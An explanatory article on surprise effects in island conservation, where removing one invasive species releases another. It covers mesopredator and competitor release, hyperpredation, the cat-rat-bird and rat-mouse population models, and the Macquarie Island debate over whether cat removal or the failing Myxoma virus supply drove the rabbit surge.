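# Surprise effects when removing one invasive species releases another

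## What is a surprise effect, and how does it arise?

In conservation biology, a surprise effect is the rapid increase of one species after people suddenly remove another that had held it down. Most known cases come from islands, where conservationists kill off introduced animals such as cats, rats and goats to save native birds and plants. Removing every cat from an island can leave the birds worse off if the cats had also been eating rats, because the rats then multiply and prey on the birds.

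### Invaders, eradication and control

Ecologists call a species invasive when people have brought it to a place where it spreads and does harm. Some invaders arrived by accident, like the rats that came ashore from ships and wrecks, and people introduced others on purpose. *Eradications as scientific experiments* (Ruffino, Krebs and colleagues, 2014) describes one of each on Bagaud, a French Mediterranean island of 58 hectares. Black rats probably arrived there in Roman times. In the mid-nineteenth century, the army planted iceplants, succulents that grow in thick mats, to hold the banks around its small forts together. Elsewhere, people often released cats and mongooses to get rid of rats, but these predators then began killing birds (Fan, Kuang and Feng, 2005, *Cats protecting birds revisited*).

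Islands suffer most from invasive species. Their food webs are simple, many of their species live nowhere else, and birds that evolved without mammals have no defence against those that raid nests. A 1985 estimate cited by Fan and colleagues attributes 42% of past island bird extinctions mainly to introduced predators. *Mammal invaders on islands* (Courchamp, Chapuis and Pascal, 2003) names rats, cats, goats, rabbits and pigs as the few mammals that do most of the damage. It also points out that many invaders can live on one island, where they affect each other as well as the native species. Fan and colleagues count at least 80 islands with both cats and rats.

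The two remedies are control and eradication. Control keeps an invader's numbers low by regularly killing some of the population, and must continue for as long as people want the result. Eradication removes every individual from a place that no neighbouring population can recolonise, and it ends the problem only if nothing survives. On Bagaud, the team trapped 1,923 rats before it relied on poison, and two years after starting it still did not consider the eradication complete. The iceplants are harder to eradicate because their seeds can stay alive in the soil for five years. Elsewhere, people have seen sprouts after eight years of weeding, so the managers planned for ten.

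Eradications usually achieve what their planners hope for, and surprise effects are exceptions. Ruffino and colleagues list forests that regrew after rats were removed, lizards and insects that became more common, and seabirds that returned to colonies they had lost.

The exceptions arise because species limit one another's numbers. A food chain is the path along which food passes, such as from grass to rabbit to cat. On a real island, the chains cross and form a web. For example, a rat eats seeds, insects and eggs, and a cat eats both the rat and the bird that laid the eggs. Every species in the web would multiply at some rate if nothing limited it, but eventually something does. It may run out of food or nest sites, or its enemies and rivals may keep it well below the number that the food could support. If an enemy is keeping a population down, the population grows when that enemy disappears.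 Ecologists call this growth release.

Caut, Angulo and Courchamp (2009), in *Avoiding surprise effects on Surprise Island*, define the surprise effect as the "rapid increase of hitherto unnoticed species" that follows the sudden removal of an invader. The invader must have exerted some ecological force on those species, such as predation, competition or herbivory (plant-eating). Surprise Island is a New Caledonian atoll that ship rats had invaded.

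The term is more practical if it covers any species, noticed or not, that increases rapidly after the sudden removal of an invader that held it down. Taken literally, the definition covers only species that nobody had noticed, such as a few mice in the undergrowth or a weed in one gully, so it leaves out some of the best-known cases. Everyone who worked on Macquarie Island, in the Southern Ocean, knew about its rabbits long before the cats were removed.

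### Four routes to release

A surprise effect arises most simply when removing a predator releases its prey. Cats kill some of the rabbits each year, which offsets some of the births. If the cats are removed, the rabbits multiply until food or disease stops them, and by then they may have stripped the slopes of plants. Ecologists call a change that passes from the top of a food chain down to the plants a trophic cascade. The standard example is Macquarie Island's cats and rabbits, though it is disputed.

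Mesopredator release involves a top predator, a middle-ranking predator (the mesopredator) that it eats, and prey that both eat. On islands the mesopredator is usually the rat. Cats eat rats, and both eat birds, so cats harm birds directly but help them indirectly. Once the cats are gone, rats increase, and they may be worse for the birds than the cats were, since they can take eggs and chicks in great numbers. Fan and colleagues mention Amsterdam Island, in the southern Indian Ocean, where people tried to reduce the cats but gave up when rats and mice appeared to increase in response. They write that the attempt "is alleged" to have had this result, and the caution is fair because rodent numbers swing for many reasons.

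Two species can also limit each other's numbers by competing for food or space, even if neither preys on the other. Competitor release is the increase of the weaker competitor after people remove the stronger one. Rats and mice are the usual example. *Rats dying for mice* (Caut, Casanovas and colleagues, 2007) coined the term "competitor release effect" and supported the idea with field data from rodent eradications on islands. Rats also attack mice, which then avoid places where rats are common. Rats therefore act as both predators and competitors, but the result for the mice is much the same.

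The last route involves plants. Goats destroy native forest, but they can also crop an introduced vine so closely that it is barely visible. When people remove the goats to protect the forest, the vine climbs over what is left of it. A similar process, secondary invasion, occurs when other non-native plants spread into ground just cleared of an invasive one.

These routes all assume that one invader suppresses another, but some invaders help others. Bagaud's rats eat iceplant fruit all year, especially in the dry summer, when other food and fresh water are scarce. The seeds germinate better after passing through the rats, which also spread them across the island. Removing the rats therefore slows the iceplants. How a removal affects a second invader depends on how the two interact, so it can't be predicted just from their sharing an island.

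### Hyperpredation

Removing introduced prey can also be dangerous when hyperpredation is occurring. Hyperpredation is heavy predation on a native species by a predator whose numbers stay high because it has plenty of introduced prey. The native species can be at risk even if it is a small part of the predator's diet, because the introduced prey keeps feeding the predator however rare the native becomes.

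*Does the order of invasive species removal matter?* describes a clear case from the northern Channel Islands of California. Large numbers of feral pigs drew golden eagles to the islands. The eagles also killed island foxes, and by the mid-1990s three subspecies of the fox were close to extinction.

Now suppose someone removes the pigs but leaves the eagles. No population grows, so this isn't a release by any of the four routes. There are as many eagles as before, but they are hungrier, and the foxes are their remaining prey. The eagles should eventually decline or leave for lack of food, but a small fox population may not last that long. Similarly, Fan and colleagues warn that eradicating rats or rabbits can force cats to switch prey, sharply increasing the pressure on native species, and they cite a New Zealand case involving stoats and rats.

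Surprise effects and hyperpredation both arise when people treat an invader as if it lived alone. Zavaleta, Hobbs and Mooney (2001) made an influential argument against doing so in *Viewing invasive species removal in a whole-ecosystem context*, which later work on cats, rats and mice regularly cites. They accepted that eradications often bring striking benefits, but argued that removing one species in isolation can also change other parts of the ecosystem. This becomes more likely as the number of interacting invaders grows, and in the late stages of invasion, when the newcomers have eliminated native species and taken over their roles. For example, an introduced shrub may be the only nesting cover left. Zavaleta and colleagues proposed mapping the food web and each species' role before removing anything, and making the eradication one part of a longer process of assessment and restoration.

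### Cats, rats and birds in equations

A food web drawn on paper shows who eats whom, but it can't settle whether cats do the birds more good than harm. That is a question of quantities. Courchamp, Langlais and Sugihara turned it into a model in 1999, in *Cats protecting birds*, and Fan and colleagues restate the equations. Write B, R and C for the numbers of birds, rats and cats. Then

```
dB/dt = r_b·B·(1 − B/K_b) − [B/(S + B)]·η_b·R − [B/(B + R)]·μ_b·C

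dR/dt = r_r·R·(1 − η_b·η_s·R/(η_b·S + η_s·B)) − [R/(B + R)]·μ_r·C

dC/dt = r_c·C·(1 − μ_b·μ_r·C/(μ_r·B + μ_b·R))
```

Each line gives the rate at which one population changes. The three r's are intrinsic growth rates, the rates at which each species multiplies when nothing limits it. K_b is the number of birds the island can support. S is the amount of other food that rats can eat, such as seeds, leaves and insects. The η's are the rates at which rats eat birds (η_b) and other food (η_s), and the μ's are the rates at which cats eat birds (μ_b) and rats (μ_r).

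In the first line, the bird population grows more slowly as it approaches K_b, and it loses some birds to rats and some to cats. The fractions in square brackets are shares. For example, on an island with 100 birds and 900 rats, B/(B + R) is a tenth, so a tenth of the cats' hunting falls on birds. Rearranged, the long fraction in the line for rats shows that the island can feed S/η_s + B/η_b rats, the number that can live on other food plus the number that can live on birds. In the same way, the long fraction in the line for cats shows that the island can feed B/μ_b + R/μ_r cats.

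Fan and colleagues report three conclusions from the original paper. One kind of predator alone can wipe out the birds. With both kinds present, all three species may coexist stably, or the birds may die out while the cats and rats survive indefinitely. In some cases, the cats exterminate the rats but not the birds, and so save birds that the rats would have wiped out.

The protection is easiest to see with only a few birds left on an island full of rats, because most of the terms then drop out. Without cats, the rats settle at S/η_s, and each bird faces a death rate from rats of η_b/η_s. The birds recover only if their own growth rate r_b is higher than that. With cats, the rats settle lower, at (S/η_s)·(1 − 1/r_r), and the death rate for each bird becomes

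```
(η_b/η_s)·(1 − 1/r_r) + μ_b/μ_r
```

So the cats reduce the harm from rats by a fraction 1/r_r, but add harm of their own, μ_b/μ_r, which is small if cats kill birds much less readily than they kill rats.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the other food supports 1,000 rats, η_b/η_s is 1, the growth rate is 4 for rats and 0.9 for birds, and μ_b/μ_r is 0.05. Without cats there are 1,000 rats, each bird's death rate is 1, and the colony dies out. With cats there are 750 rats, each bird's death rate is 0.80 (0.75 from rats and 0.05 from cats), and the colony grows. A conservationist who removes the cats adds 250 rats and loses the birds. But if μ_b/μ_r is 0.3, for cats with a stronger preference for birds, the death rate with cats is 1.05, which is worse than with rats alone. The break-even value of μ_b/μ_r is 0.25. Whether cats protect birds therefore depends on the cats' diet and on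 how fast the rats breed, and both differ from island to island. Cats protect birds less when rats breed fast, because the rats replace most of those the cats kill.

Those figures are only rough, partly because the model has faults. Fan and colleagues point out that when the birds are gone, the number of rats that cats kill in the model depends only on the number of cats. A given group of cats would kill as many rats from a population of ten as from a population of ten thousand, which can't be right, and the calculation above depends on that term. They also object that cats and rats in the model don't interfere with others of their own kind, although field and laboratory studies find that predators do, and that the model doesn't produce the oscillations often seen in real disturbed populations.

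Their own version starts from how a cat spends its time. A cat searches, handles the birds it has caught, handles the rats it has caught, and wastes some time on other cats. Adding up those four parts gives the number of birds that one cat catches per unit of time:

```
α_cb·B / (1 + α_cb·t_chb·B + α_cr·t_chr·R + α_cc·t_cw·(C − 1))
```

Here α_cb and α_cr measure how efficiently a cat finds birds and rats, t_chb and t_chr are the times it needs to deal with one bird and one rat, α_cc is the rate at which cats meet, and t_cw is the time each meeting wastes. Rats appear in the denominator because dealing with them leaves a cat less time for birds.

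With the repaired equations, mesopredator release still occurs, in two forms. Fan and colleagues call it severe when the surge in rats after cats are suppressed drives the birds extinct, and mild when the rats do more damage than before but the birds survive. They derive a condition sufficient for the severe form, and they agree with the 1999 paper that eradicating the cats is not always the best way to protect the birds. The result holds under a different account of how predators feed, which is a reason to trust it, at least as a possibility, though neither model measures what happens on a real island.

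Fan and colleagues cite Rogers and Heard (2000) on when mesopredator release is most likely. It is most likely when the top predator keeps its prey well below the number that food could support, when the food web lacks extensive omnivory, and when there are few kinds of top predator or people remove all of them together. The first condition seems the most important to remember. If food already limits the rats, the cats are killing animals that would mostly have starved, and removing the cats changes little.

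The 1999 equations also show why hyperpredation is so abrupt. If poison killed all the rats in a week on the island with 100 birds and 900 rats, the cats would remain, and the birds' share of their hunting would rise from a tenth to the whole. Each bird's risk from cats would therefore rise tenfold. In Fan and colleagues' version, the size of the jump depends on how much time the cats had spent hunting rats. In both versions, the island can then feed far fewer cats, and the birds have to survive until starvation reduces the cats to that number.

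### Rats and mice in equations

Competitor release needs only two species, and the arithmetic is short enough to do in full. The standard equations for two competitors, as LibreTexts' *Interspecific (Two Species) Competition*, a chapter of a free online textbook, gives them, are

```
dN1/dt = r1·N1·(K1 − N1 − a12·N2)/K1
dN2/dt = r2·N2·(K2 − N2 − a21·N1)/K2
```

N1 and N2 are the sizes of the two populations, r1 and r2 are their intrinsic growth rates, and K1 and K2 are their carrying capacities, the sizes each would reach without the other. The coefficient a12 is the number of individuals of species 1 that would slow species 1's growth as much as one individual of species 2 does.

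Take an island that could hold 1,000 mice or 200 rats. Let one rat cost the mice as much as 4 extra mice would, and let one mouse cost the rats as much as 0.05 of a rat. Neither population changes when the bracket in its equation is zero, which gives

```
mice:  M + 4R = 1,000
rats:  R + 0.05M = 200
```

The solution is 250 mice and about 188 rats. If the rats disappear, the mice increase to 1,000, four times as many. With a growth rate of 3 a year, which without any limits would multiply the population roughly twentyfold in a year, the mice would go from 250 to 900 in about thirteen months.

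*The competitor release effect applied to carnivore species* (Lozano, Casanovas and colleagues, 2013) describes a model that Caut and colleagues used to study what happens when both species are poisoned. The model adds a term to each of the standard competition equations for the constant share ω of the population that control kills in each period. For the mice, this term is −ω·M. Moving it inside the bracket shows that it has exactly the same effect as cutting the mice's carrying capacity by the fraction ω/r, where r is their growth rate. Poison that kills at half a species' growth rate therefore halves the number that the island can hold.

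Suppose bait halves the rats' capacity, to 100, and cuts the mice's by a fifth, to 800. Then M + 4R = 800 and R + 0.05M = 100, which gives 500 mice and 75 rats. This is twice as many mice as before baiting, even though the mice eat the poison too.

| What the bait does to carrying capacity | Rats | Mice |
|---|---|---|
| No bait | 188 | 250 |
| Halves both | 94 | 125 |
| Halves the rats', cuts the mice's by a fifth | 75 | 500 |
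| Halves the rats', leaves the mice's alone | 63 | 750 |
| Cuts the rats' by 80%, the mice's by 32% | 8 | 650 |
| All rats gone, no more bait | 0 | 1,000 |

On this island, mice increase whenever the bait cuts the rats' capacity by more than 1.25 times as much as the mice's. An equal cut reduces both species together. A more specific poison (fourth row) and a stronger dose of the third row's bait (fifth row) both leave more mice. *Rats dying for mice* reports this as a general and counter-intuitive result, with stronger and more specific control causing a larger competitor release. Its abstract gives the same condition in words, saying that the weaker species increases when it gains more from its rivals' deaths than it loses to the poison.

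Cutting both species' capacities equally is hard. The cut in capacity is ω/r, so a poison that kills the same share of rats and mice reduces the capacity of the faster breeder less. If mice multiply two and a half times as fast as rats, an unselective bait that halves the rats' capacity cuts the mice's by only a fifth (third row of the table).

Caut and colleagues also found that controlling both species can allow them to coexist. If each rat reduces the number of mice the island can support by 6 instead of 4, 200 rats leave no room for mice, which persist only as strays or new arrivals from boats. With the same bait, the equations settle at about 286 mice and 86 rats. This is a surprise effect in Caut, Angulo and Courchamp's narrow sense, because a trapper who surveyed the island beforehand might have caught no mice.

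Lozano and colleagues applied the model to three European carnivores that gamekeepers often kill together: the badger (growth rate 0.46), the pine marten (0.57) and the red fox (1.1). In the simulations, every species had a capacity of 30 animals, all competed equally, and control killed the same share of each species in every period. Badgers and martens always declined. Foxes increased when control was moderate and competition was not too weak, and at most they doubled. With competition coefficients of 0.5 and 30% killed per period, populations that start at 15 animals each end at about 20 foxes, 4 martens and no badgers. The growth rates came from British populations, but Lozano and colleagues say they assumed equal capacities and equal competition for convenience because they lacked field data. They offered the fox result as a prediction for others to test.

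Between the first and third rows of the rat and mouse table, the number of mice doubles, but total pressure on the food the two species share falls by a fifth. Counting each rat as 4 mice, they eat as much of that food as 1,000 mice would in the first row and 800 in the third. Whether the island is better off depends on what the mice eat that the rats did not, which competition models do not include.

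## What happened on Macquarie Island after the cats were removed?

After conservation staff killed the last cat on Macquarie Island in 2000, the island's rabbits multiplied and stripped large areas of vegetation. Ecologists disagree about how much the loss of the cats contributed to the surge, because the supply of a virus that had kept rabbits scarce failed at almost the same time.

### Cats, rabbits and a virus

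Macquarie Island covers 12,785 hectares about halfway between New Zealand and Antarctica and is part of the Australian state of Tasmania. Sealers discovered it in 1810, and until 1919 gangs hunted its seals and penguins for skins and oil. Ship rats and mice came ashore by accident. Cats arrived by about 1820, and sealers released rabbits for food in 1878. According to the Australian Antarctic Division, which runs the island's research station, rabbit grazing was badly damaging the native plants by 1960.

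Early attempts to poison and shoot the rabbits made little difference. In 1968 staff introduced the European rabbit flea, which carries the Myxoma virus, and in 1978 they released the virus itself. Infected rabbits usually die within 8 to 12 days. Conditions on the island didn't suit the disease, so staff had to release it again almost every year by hitting live rabbits with air-gun pellets soaked in the virus.

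According to the Antarctic Division, rabbits peaked at 130,000 in 1978 and then fell to about 20,000. Terauds, Doube and colleagues (2014) remodelled the counts in *Using long-term population trends of an invasive herbivore to quantify the impact* and estimated more than 350,000 rabbits in the late 1970s and fewer than 30,000 through the 1980s and early 1990s. By either estimate, the population fell by more than 80%.

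Copson and Whinam (1998), in *Response of Vegetation on Subantarctic Macquarie Island to Reduced Rabbit Grazing*, found that plants first grew more luxuriantly, and that the abundance of species changed after two to three years. After eight to ten years, some species had appeared on the study sites for the first time and others had disappeared.

The virus also increased the threat to seabirds through hyperpredation, as cats that had eaten mostly rabbits switched to birds. In *Cats, Rabbits, Birds, and Viruses, Oh My!*, a student's mathematical model of the island, Soucy cites a drop of almost half in the number of burrow-nesting seabird colonies during the 1980s. Cats had been a serious threat even when rabbits were plentiful. An estimate from the early 1970s put the number of seabirds they killed at 60,000 a year.

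Sources date the cat eradication differently because the effort grew in stages. *Eradication of cats from Macquarie Island* (Robinson and Copson, 2014) describes 22 years of control from 1974, followed by a campaign from 1996 to 2002 in which staff caught 761 cats. The Antarctic Division dates the effort from 1985. According to *Methodology and challenges of a complex multi-species eradication in the sub-Antarctic* (Springer, 2016), the Tasmania Parks and Wildlife Service began the federally funded final project in 1998 and removed the last cat in 2000. Cat numbers therefore fell over several years, which matters for the statistics below.

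Rabbit numbers then surged. Soucy's sources give about 10,000 rabbits in 2000 and 130,000 in 2006, while Terauds and colleagues estimate a peak of about 221,000 in 2005. In *Rabbit Scourge Strips Macquarie Island Bare*, published in May 2004, the seal biologist Corey Bradshaw describes returning in December after 18 months away and walking to Cabbage Cove, named for the dense stand of Macquarie Island cabbage on its slopes. The cabbage was gone, and the remaining tussock grass was in dirty, matted clumps with rabbit tunnels through them. Rangers were still spreading virus and shooting rabbits at the time.

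### Measuring the damage

Earlier observations of this kind were scattered, but Bergstrom, Lucieer and colleagues (2009) measured the changes across the whole island in *Indirect effects of invasive species removal devastate World Heritage Island*. They combined rabbit counts that the parks service had kept since 1974 with plant surveys and satellite images.

*Changes in vegetation on Macquarie Island 2000 to 2007* (Bergstrom, Kiefer and colleagues, 2013), the data record that accompanies the study, describes the fieldwork. In the summer of 2000 to 2001, Kate Kiefer marked out 18 plots of 25 square metres in a range of vegetation types. In each plot, she estimated by eye how much ground each plant species covered in five random one-metre squares. The team resurveyed the plots in April 2007. To measure change across the whole island, they compared a Landsat image from December 2000 with a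 sharper Quickbird image from March 2007. They first averaged the Quickbird pixels up to Landsat's 25 metres and corrected both images for terrain, lighting and atmosphere.

The comparison showed rapid change across the landscape, from tall tussock grassland and herbfields of large-leaved plants called megaherbs to short grazed lawn or bare ground. *The importance of integrating science and management* (Kirkpatrick 2009) also describes massive changes in the cover of tall tussock and megaherbs. By the time the dispute broke out, Tasmania had listed four of the island's plant species as endangered.

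Comparing two images taken by different satellites in different months can produce false differences, but the plots on the ground help check for these, and no one in the dispute denies that rabbits did the damage. The images and plots can't show why there were so many rabbits, so that part of the argument depends on the rabbit counts alone.

Bergstrom and colleagues fitted statistical models that related rabbit numbers to the weather and to whether cats and the virus were present. They used two versions of the data. In the version that began in 1974, before the virus, the best predictors of rabbit numbers were the virus and rainfall. Cats became a significant predictor only when they left the virus out of the model. The other version began in 1978, so the virus counted as present in every year.

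The second version is weak because it treats the virus as present throughout, so a model can't attribute any change in rabbit numbers to the virus, even if releases have dwindled to almost nothing. The model can then attribute the changes around 2000 only to the cats or the weather. Bergstrom and colleagues held the virus constant because they wanted to know what removing cats did while the virus was in use, which is a sensible question if the virus was still being used effectively.

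### The virus runs out

In a 2009 comment, *Cats, rabbits, Myxoma virus, and vegetation on Macquarie Island*, Dowding, Murphy and colleagues argued that releases of the virus had not stayed steady. No new stock reached the island between early 1999 and late 2000, so staff saved what they had for the areas that rabbits were damaging most. The laboratory that supplied the virus made its last batch in October 2000, and it expired in April 2002. Staff used those vials irregularly, over smaller and smaller areas, until they ran out in 2006.

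The virus may have been weakening as well. Blood samples from live rabbits in 2004 showed widespread antibodies, so many rabbits had survived exposure to it. A rabbit that survived a mild strain would also carry antibodies, so they don't on their own establish resistance, which is how Springer later described the result. Dowding and colleagues said only that it was consistent with the decline in the virus's effectiveness seen elsewhere.

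The researchers proposed that four things together drove the surge in rabbits: fewer virus releases, the loss of the cats, a favourable climate and plentiful food. After 20 years with few rabbits, palatable plants grew thickly on the slopes. Autumns were also warmer than average in four of the six years after 2001, which may have helped young rabbits survive. The researchers thought the regrowth had almost certainly helped, but they did not measure how much it or the warmer autumns contributed.

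Springer, one of Dowding's co-authors, worked for the parks service that had carried out the cat eradication, so the comment partly defended his own agency's work. But its facts about the virus supply are easy to check, and Bergstrom and colleagues accepted the expiry date when they redid their calculations.

Another objection was that rabbits had been just as numerous while cats were still on the island. Rabbits arrived about 60 years after cats and still flourished, with numbers peaking in 1950, 1965–66 and 1977–78. On the original counting plots, rabbit levels in 2005 and 2006 were only about half those of 1978, and the claim that they had returned to earlier levels depended on plots added after 2004. Bergstrom and colleagues defended the newer plots, citing an independent report in their favour. Later modelling by Terauds and colleagues supports Dowding on the comparison with earlier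 numbers, as it puts the later peak at 221,000, well below the earlier peak of more than 350,000.

Bergstrom and colleagues answered the historical argument by pointing out that seabirds were far more abundant when rabbits arrived, so cats had plenty of other prey. Seabirds were still a significant part of the cats' diet in the early 1970s, but by 1997 rabbits were their only dominant food. Cats might therefore have preyed much more heavily on rabbits in the 1990s than ever before. That is possible, but abundant seabirds could also have kept cat numbers high, leaving more cats to hunt rabbits. Without counts of cats from the earlier periods, it is hard to say which effect was larger.

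### How many rabbits could the cats hold down?

Bergstrom and colleagues also calculated from the cats' diet that the cats could eat 4,000 to 13,700 rabbits a year, which was most or all of the rabbits then on the island. Dowding and colleagues objected that this calculation ignores births. In the 1974–75 season, each breeding female produced 19.3 young on average, so 2,000 surviving females would bear 38,600 in a year, nearly three times the most the cats could eat.

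Births are also a poor comparison for the number of rabbits the cats ate, because most young rabbits die before they can breed. Soucy cites first-year losses of up to 90% in the wild. At that rate, only 3,860 of the 38,600 would survive, slightly fewer than the lowest estimate of how many the cats ate. The useful comparison is with the number of rabbits the population would gain in a year without cats, after all other deaths.

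Soucy's work allows a rough estimate. To grow from 10,000 to 130,000 in six years, on an island that could feed 187,500, the rabbits needed a maximum growth rate of about 0.62 a year. With N rabbits on the island, the standard equation for growth towards a limit then gives a yearly gain of

```
0.62·N·(1 − N/187,500)
```

| Rabbits on the island | Yearly gain without cats | Can cats that eat 4,000 to 13,700 a year cancel it? |
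|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 5,900 | Yes, unless they eat near the low figure |
| 20,000 | 11,100 | Only if they eat near the high figure |
| 50,000 | 22,700 | No |
| 130,000 | 24,700 | No |

If the cats ate 13,700 rabbits a year, they could hold the rabbit population down as long as it stayed below about 26,000. If they ate 4,000 a year, the limit would be about 6,700. Above the limit, the rabbits would keep increasing until food ran short.

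The calculation is rough. It relies on disputed counts, and it overstates the cats' effect on rabbit numbers by assuming that every rabbit a cat ate would otherwise have lived and by using a growth rate from years when some virus was still present. Even so, it suggests that the diet argument is stronger than Dowding and colleagues allowed, but only for a rabbit population that something else had already reduced to a low level.

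Experiments in semi-arid Australia had shown that predators can regulate rabbits at low density but not once the rabbits reach higher numbers. Dowding and colleagues suggested that the virus might have reduced rabbits on Macquarie to a density at which cats could hold them through the 1980s and 1990s, though they said there was no evidence for or against this. This idea would explain both why rabbits boomed in 1978, when the island had many cats, and why they might boom again once the cats had gone.

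Cats and the virus probably also affected each other. Dowding and colleagues pointed out that myxomatosis blinds rabbits while they are still active, so cats may have caught sick animals that would otherwise have recovered. The two together would then have killed more rabbits than the sum of what each killed alone. Soucy's model contains an effect in the other direction. It calculates R0, the average number of rabbits that one sick rabbit infects when the disease is new:

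```
without cats:   R0 = β·K / μ
with C cats:    R0 = β·K·(1 − p_S·C/α) / (μ + p_I·C)
```

Here β is the rate at which a sick rabbit infects others, K is the rabbits' carrying capacity, μ is the death rate from the disease, and α is the rabbits' growth rate. A cat kills healthy rabbits at rate p_S and infected ones at rate p_I. Cats lower R0 by leaving fewer healthy rabbits to infect and by eating sick ones before they can pass the disease on. The first effect matters far more, because the virus kills infected rabbits quickly anyway. In Soucy's simulations, the disease eventually died out when cats were present and persisted when they were absent.

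Removing the cats might have helped the virus spread and let some of the rabbits it weakened survive. Nobody measured either effect on the island, and the yearly releases of the virus would have made both hard to detect.

### The re-analysis

Bergstrom, Lucieer and colleagues replied in *Management implications of the Macquarie Island trophic cascade revisited* with a new analysis. They replaced the crude distinction between virus present and virus absent with parks service data on how many live rabbits staff hit with virus-soaked pellets each year. Hits fell in 2000 but were generally within or above the earlier range in later years. Because the last batch expired in 2002, they set the number of hits to 1 for each year from 2003 to 2006, assuming that the virus was still around but that new releases did little.

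They then fitted models to a lower and a higher set of rabbit estimates for 1991 to 2006. The models predict the base-10 logarithm of rabbit numbers, so each coefficient corresponds to a factor that multiplies the predicted number of rabbits.

| | Lower rabbit estimates | Higher rabbit estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of having no cats | +0.165 (P = 0.004) | +0.248 (P = 0.007) |
| The same, as a multiple of rabbit numbers | 1.46 | 1.77 |
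| Effect of each virus hit | −0.00034 (P = 0.033) | −0.00039 (P = 0.11) |
| Fall in yearly hits that matches the cat effect | 485 | 636 |

Bergstrom and colleagues concluded that the loss of the cats had a large effect, adding about 20,000 rabbits on the lower estimates and 40,000 on the higher ones, and that the virus had a small effect. But the virus coefficient is for exposing one rabbit to the virus once, while the cat coefficient is for losing every cat on the island, so the two can't be compared as they stand.

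The last row of the table shows that, on the lower estimates, losing 485 hits a year would raise rabbit numbers by as much as losing all the cats. Bergstrom and colleagues plot the yearly hits on a scale that runs up to 1,600, so a fall of several hundred is realistic. If staff had been hitting 1,000 rabbits a year and then effectively stopped, the same model predicts that rabbit numbers would multiply by about 2.2, compared with 1.46 for losing the cats. On the higher estimates, the virus effect isn't statistically significant, but with only 16 years of data, that is weak evidence that the effect is small.

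The number of hits is also a poor measure of disease. One infected rabbit might start an outbreak or die alone in its burrow, and the parks service had recorded very few signs of an outbreak in some areas around 2000. A regression tends to underestimate the effect of such a noisy measure, and it can attribute the rest of that effect to a more precisely measured variable that changes at about the same time, such as the presence or absence of cats.

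The estimated effect of removing cats may also be too small because removing a predator changes how fast its prey grows, and numbers then take years to build up. A model with one rabbit level for years with cats and another for years without them averages the early cat-free years, when rabbits were still scarce, with the later ones. Neither 1.46 nor 1.77 should be read as the contribution of cat removal to the increase in rabbits, which was at least sevenfold. A model of yearly growth rates would have suited the question better than one of yearly numbers.

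### What the two failures hide

The cats were removed from the island at about the same time as the use of the myxoma virus against rabbits changed, so the effects of the two are hard to separate. Comparing the rabbit estimates of Terauds and colleagues with Dowding and colleagues' account of the virus shows the gaps in the evidence.

| Years | Cats | Myxoma virus | Rabbits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid to late 1970s | Present, little controlled | None until late 1978 | Peak above 350,000 |
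| 1980s and early 1990s | Present, under control | Released nearly every year | Below 30,000 |
| Late 1990s to 2000 | Under intensive killing, then gone | No new stock from early 1999 | Starting to rise |
| 2001 to 2002 | None | Last batch, used irregularly | Rising |
| 2003 to 2006 | None | Expired, then used up | Peak of 221,000 in 2005 |
| 2007 to 2010 | None | None | Down to about 136,000 |

The first row shows that cats without the virus did not keep rabbits scarce, and the second shows that cats and the virus together did. Separating their effects would also require a long period with a working virus and no cats, which the island never had. The closest period was 2001 and 2002, when staff had some unexpired virus but spread it thinly. Any estimate of the cats' separate effect depends heavily on those two years.

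The order of events in the late 1990s might have helped separate the effects of losing the cats and losing the virus, but the sources disagree on when rabbit numbers began to rise. Terauds and colleagues date the rise to the late 1990s, when staff were killing the remaining cats and the virus was about to run short. *Thirty years of vegetation dynamics in response to a fluctuating rabbit population*, a study of long-term plots, reports that monthly rabbit counts stayed low until 2001–02. A rise starting in 2002 could be a delayed response to the loss of either the cats or the virus.

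In the last row, rabbits declined after their peak with neither cats nor the virus to stop them, which suggests that they had begun to run out of food. Bergstrom and colleagues accepted this possibility but wanted supporting data.

The loss of the cats probably made the rabbit surge larger or faster. Bergstrom and colleagues' 2009 claim that the eradication precipitated the change is too strong if it means the eradication was the only cause, because cats alone had failed to prevent equally high rabbit numbers before. Dowding and colleagues' view that there was little evidence of cats ever controlling rabbits is also too strong for the years after 1978, when rabbits were few enough for cats to make a difference.

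### Foresight and cost

Dowding and colleagues point out that managers recognised in their 1996 plan for removing the cats that rabbits might increase, although the Macquarie story is often told as if they had not foreseen it. The plan also set aside money for Myxoma virus and made rabbit control part of the operation. Bergstrom and colleagues replied that the possible increase took up a single sentence, and that the plan was mainly concerned with the risk that killing rabbits without killing cats would lead the cats to prey on the remaining seabirds.

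Both descriptions can be right. The planners knew that rabbits could increase and relied on the virus to prevent it. They didn't know that production would end in 2000, so they had no reason to expect an increase on the scale that followed. The plan was weak because it depended on one product from one supplier. When the supply stopped, staff stretched the remaining stock, and the Tasmanian and Australian governments did not commit money to eradicate the rabbits until June 2007. Bergstrom and colleagues suggest that a better forecast of the cats' effect would have brought other control methods and funding sooner. The rising rabbit numbers were also a warning, whatever the cause.

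They also said that further conservation would cost more than A$24 million. Many readers took this as the cost of having removed the cats. Dowding and colleagues objected that the parks service had planned since 1991 to remove or control rabbits, rats and mice as soon as it had the means. Most of the money was for bait, ships and helicopters, and the cost would have been much the same if the cats had stayed and there had been fewer rabbits. This is a good objection to using the A$24 million as a measure of the damage, but it doesn't account for the lost plants or the years of erosion.

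Bergstrom and colleagues argued that funding a broader operation might have served the island better than proceeding one step at a time. In the 1990s, however, no method existed for clearing rabbits and rodents from an island that size. Even when planning for the Macquarie operation began, the largest island cleared of ship rats covered about 1,000 hectares, and the largest cleared of house mice covered 800. The choice in the 1990s was therefore to kill the cats first or to leave them for another decade or more, while they killed an estimated 60,000 seabirds a year.

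Seabirds benefited quickly once the cats were gone. Grey petrels bred on the island in 2000 after an absence of more than 80 years. Cape petrels bred there for the first time on record, soft-plumaged petrels appeared to be settling for the first time, and blue petrels and fairy prions began to return from offshore rock stacks. Dowding and colleagues criticized the 2009 paper for omitting these gains. Bergstrom and colleagues replied that they had never questioned whether the cats should be removed.

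### Clearing the rabbits, rats and mice

In 2001 a New Zealand team removed Norway rats from Campbell Island, which is nearly as large as Macquarie and almost as remote. This made eradication on Macquarie seem more feasible. In late 2004 the Tasmania Parks and Wildlife Service began planning to eradicate rabbits, ship rats and mice together, because one poison bait could kill all three. Planners expected the bait, cereal pellets containing the anticoagulant brodifacoum at 20 parts per million, to eliminate the rodents and more than 99% of the rabbits. Hunters with dogs would then find the rest. The two governments shared a budget of A$24.7 million.

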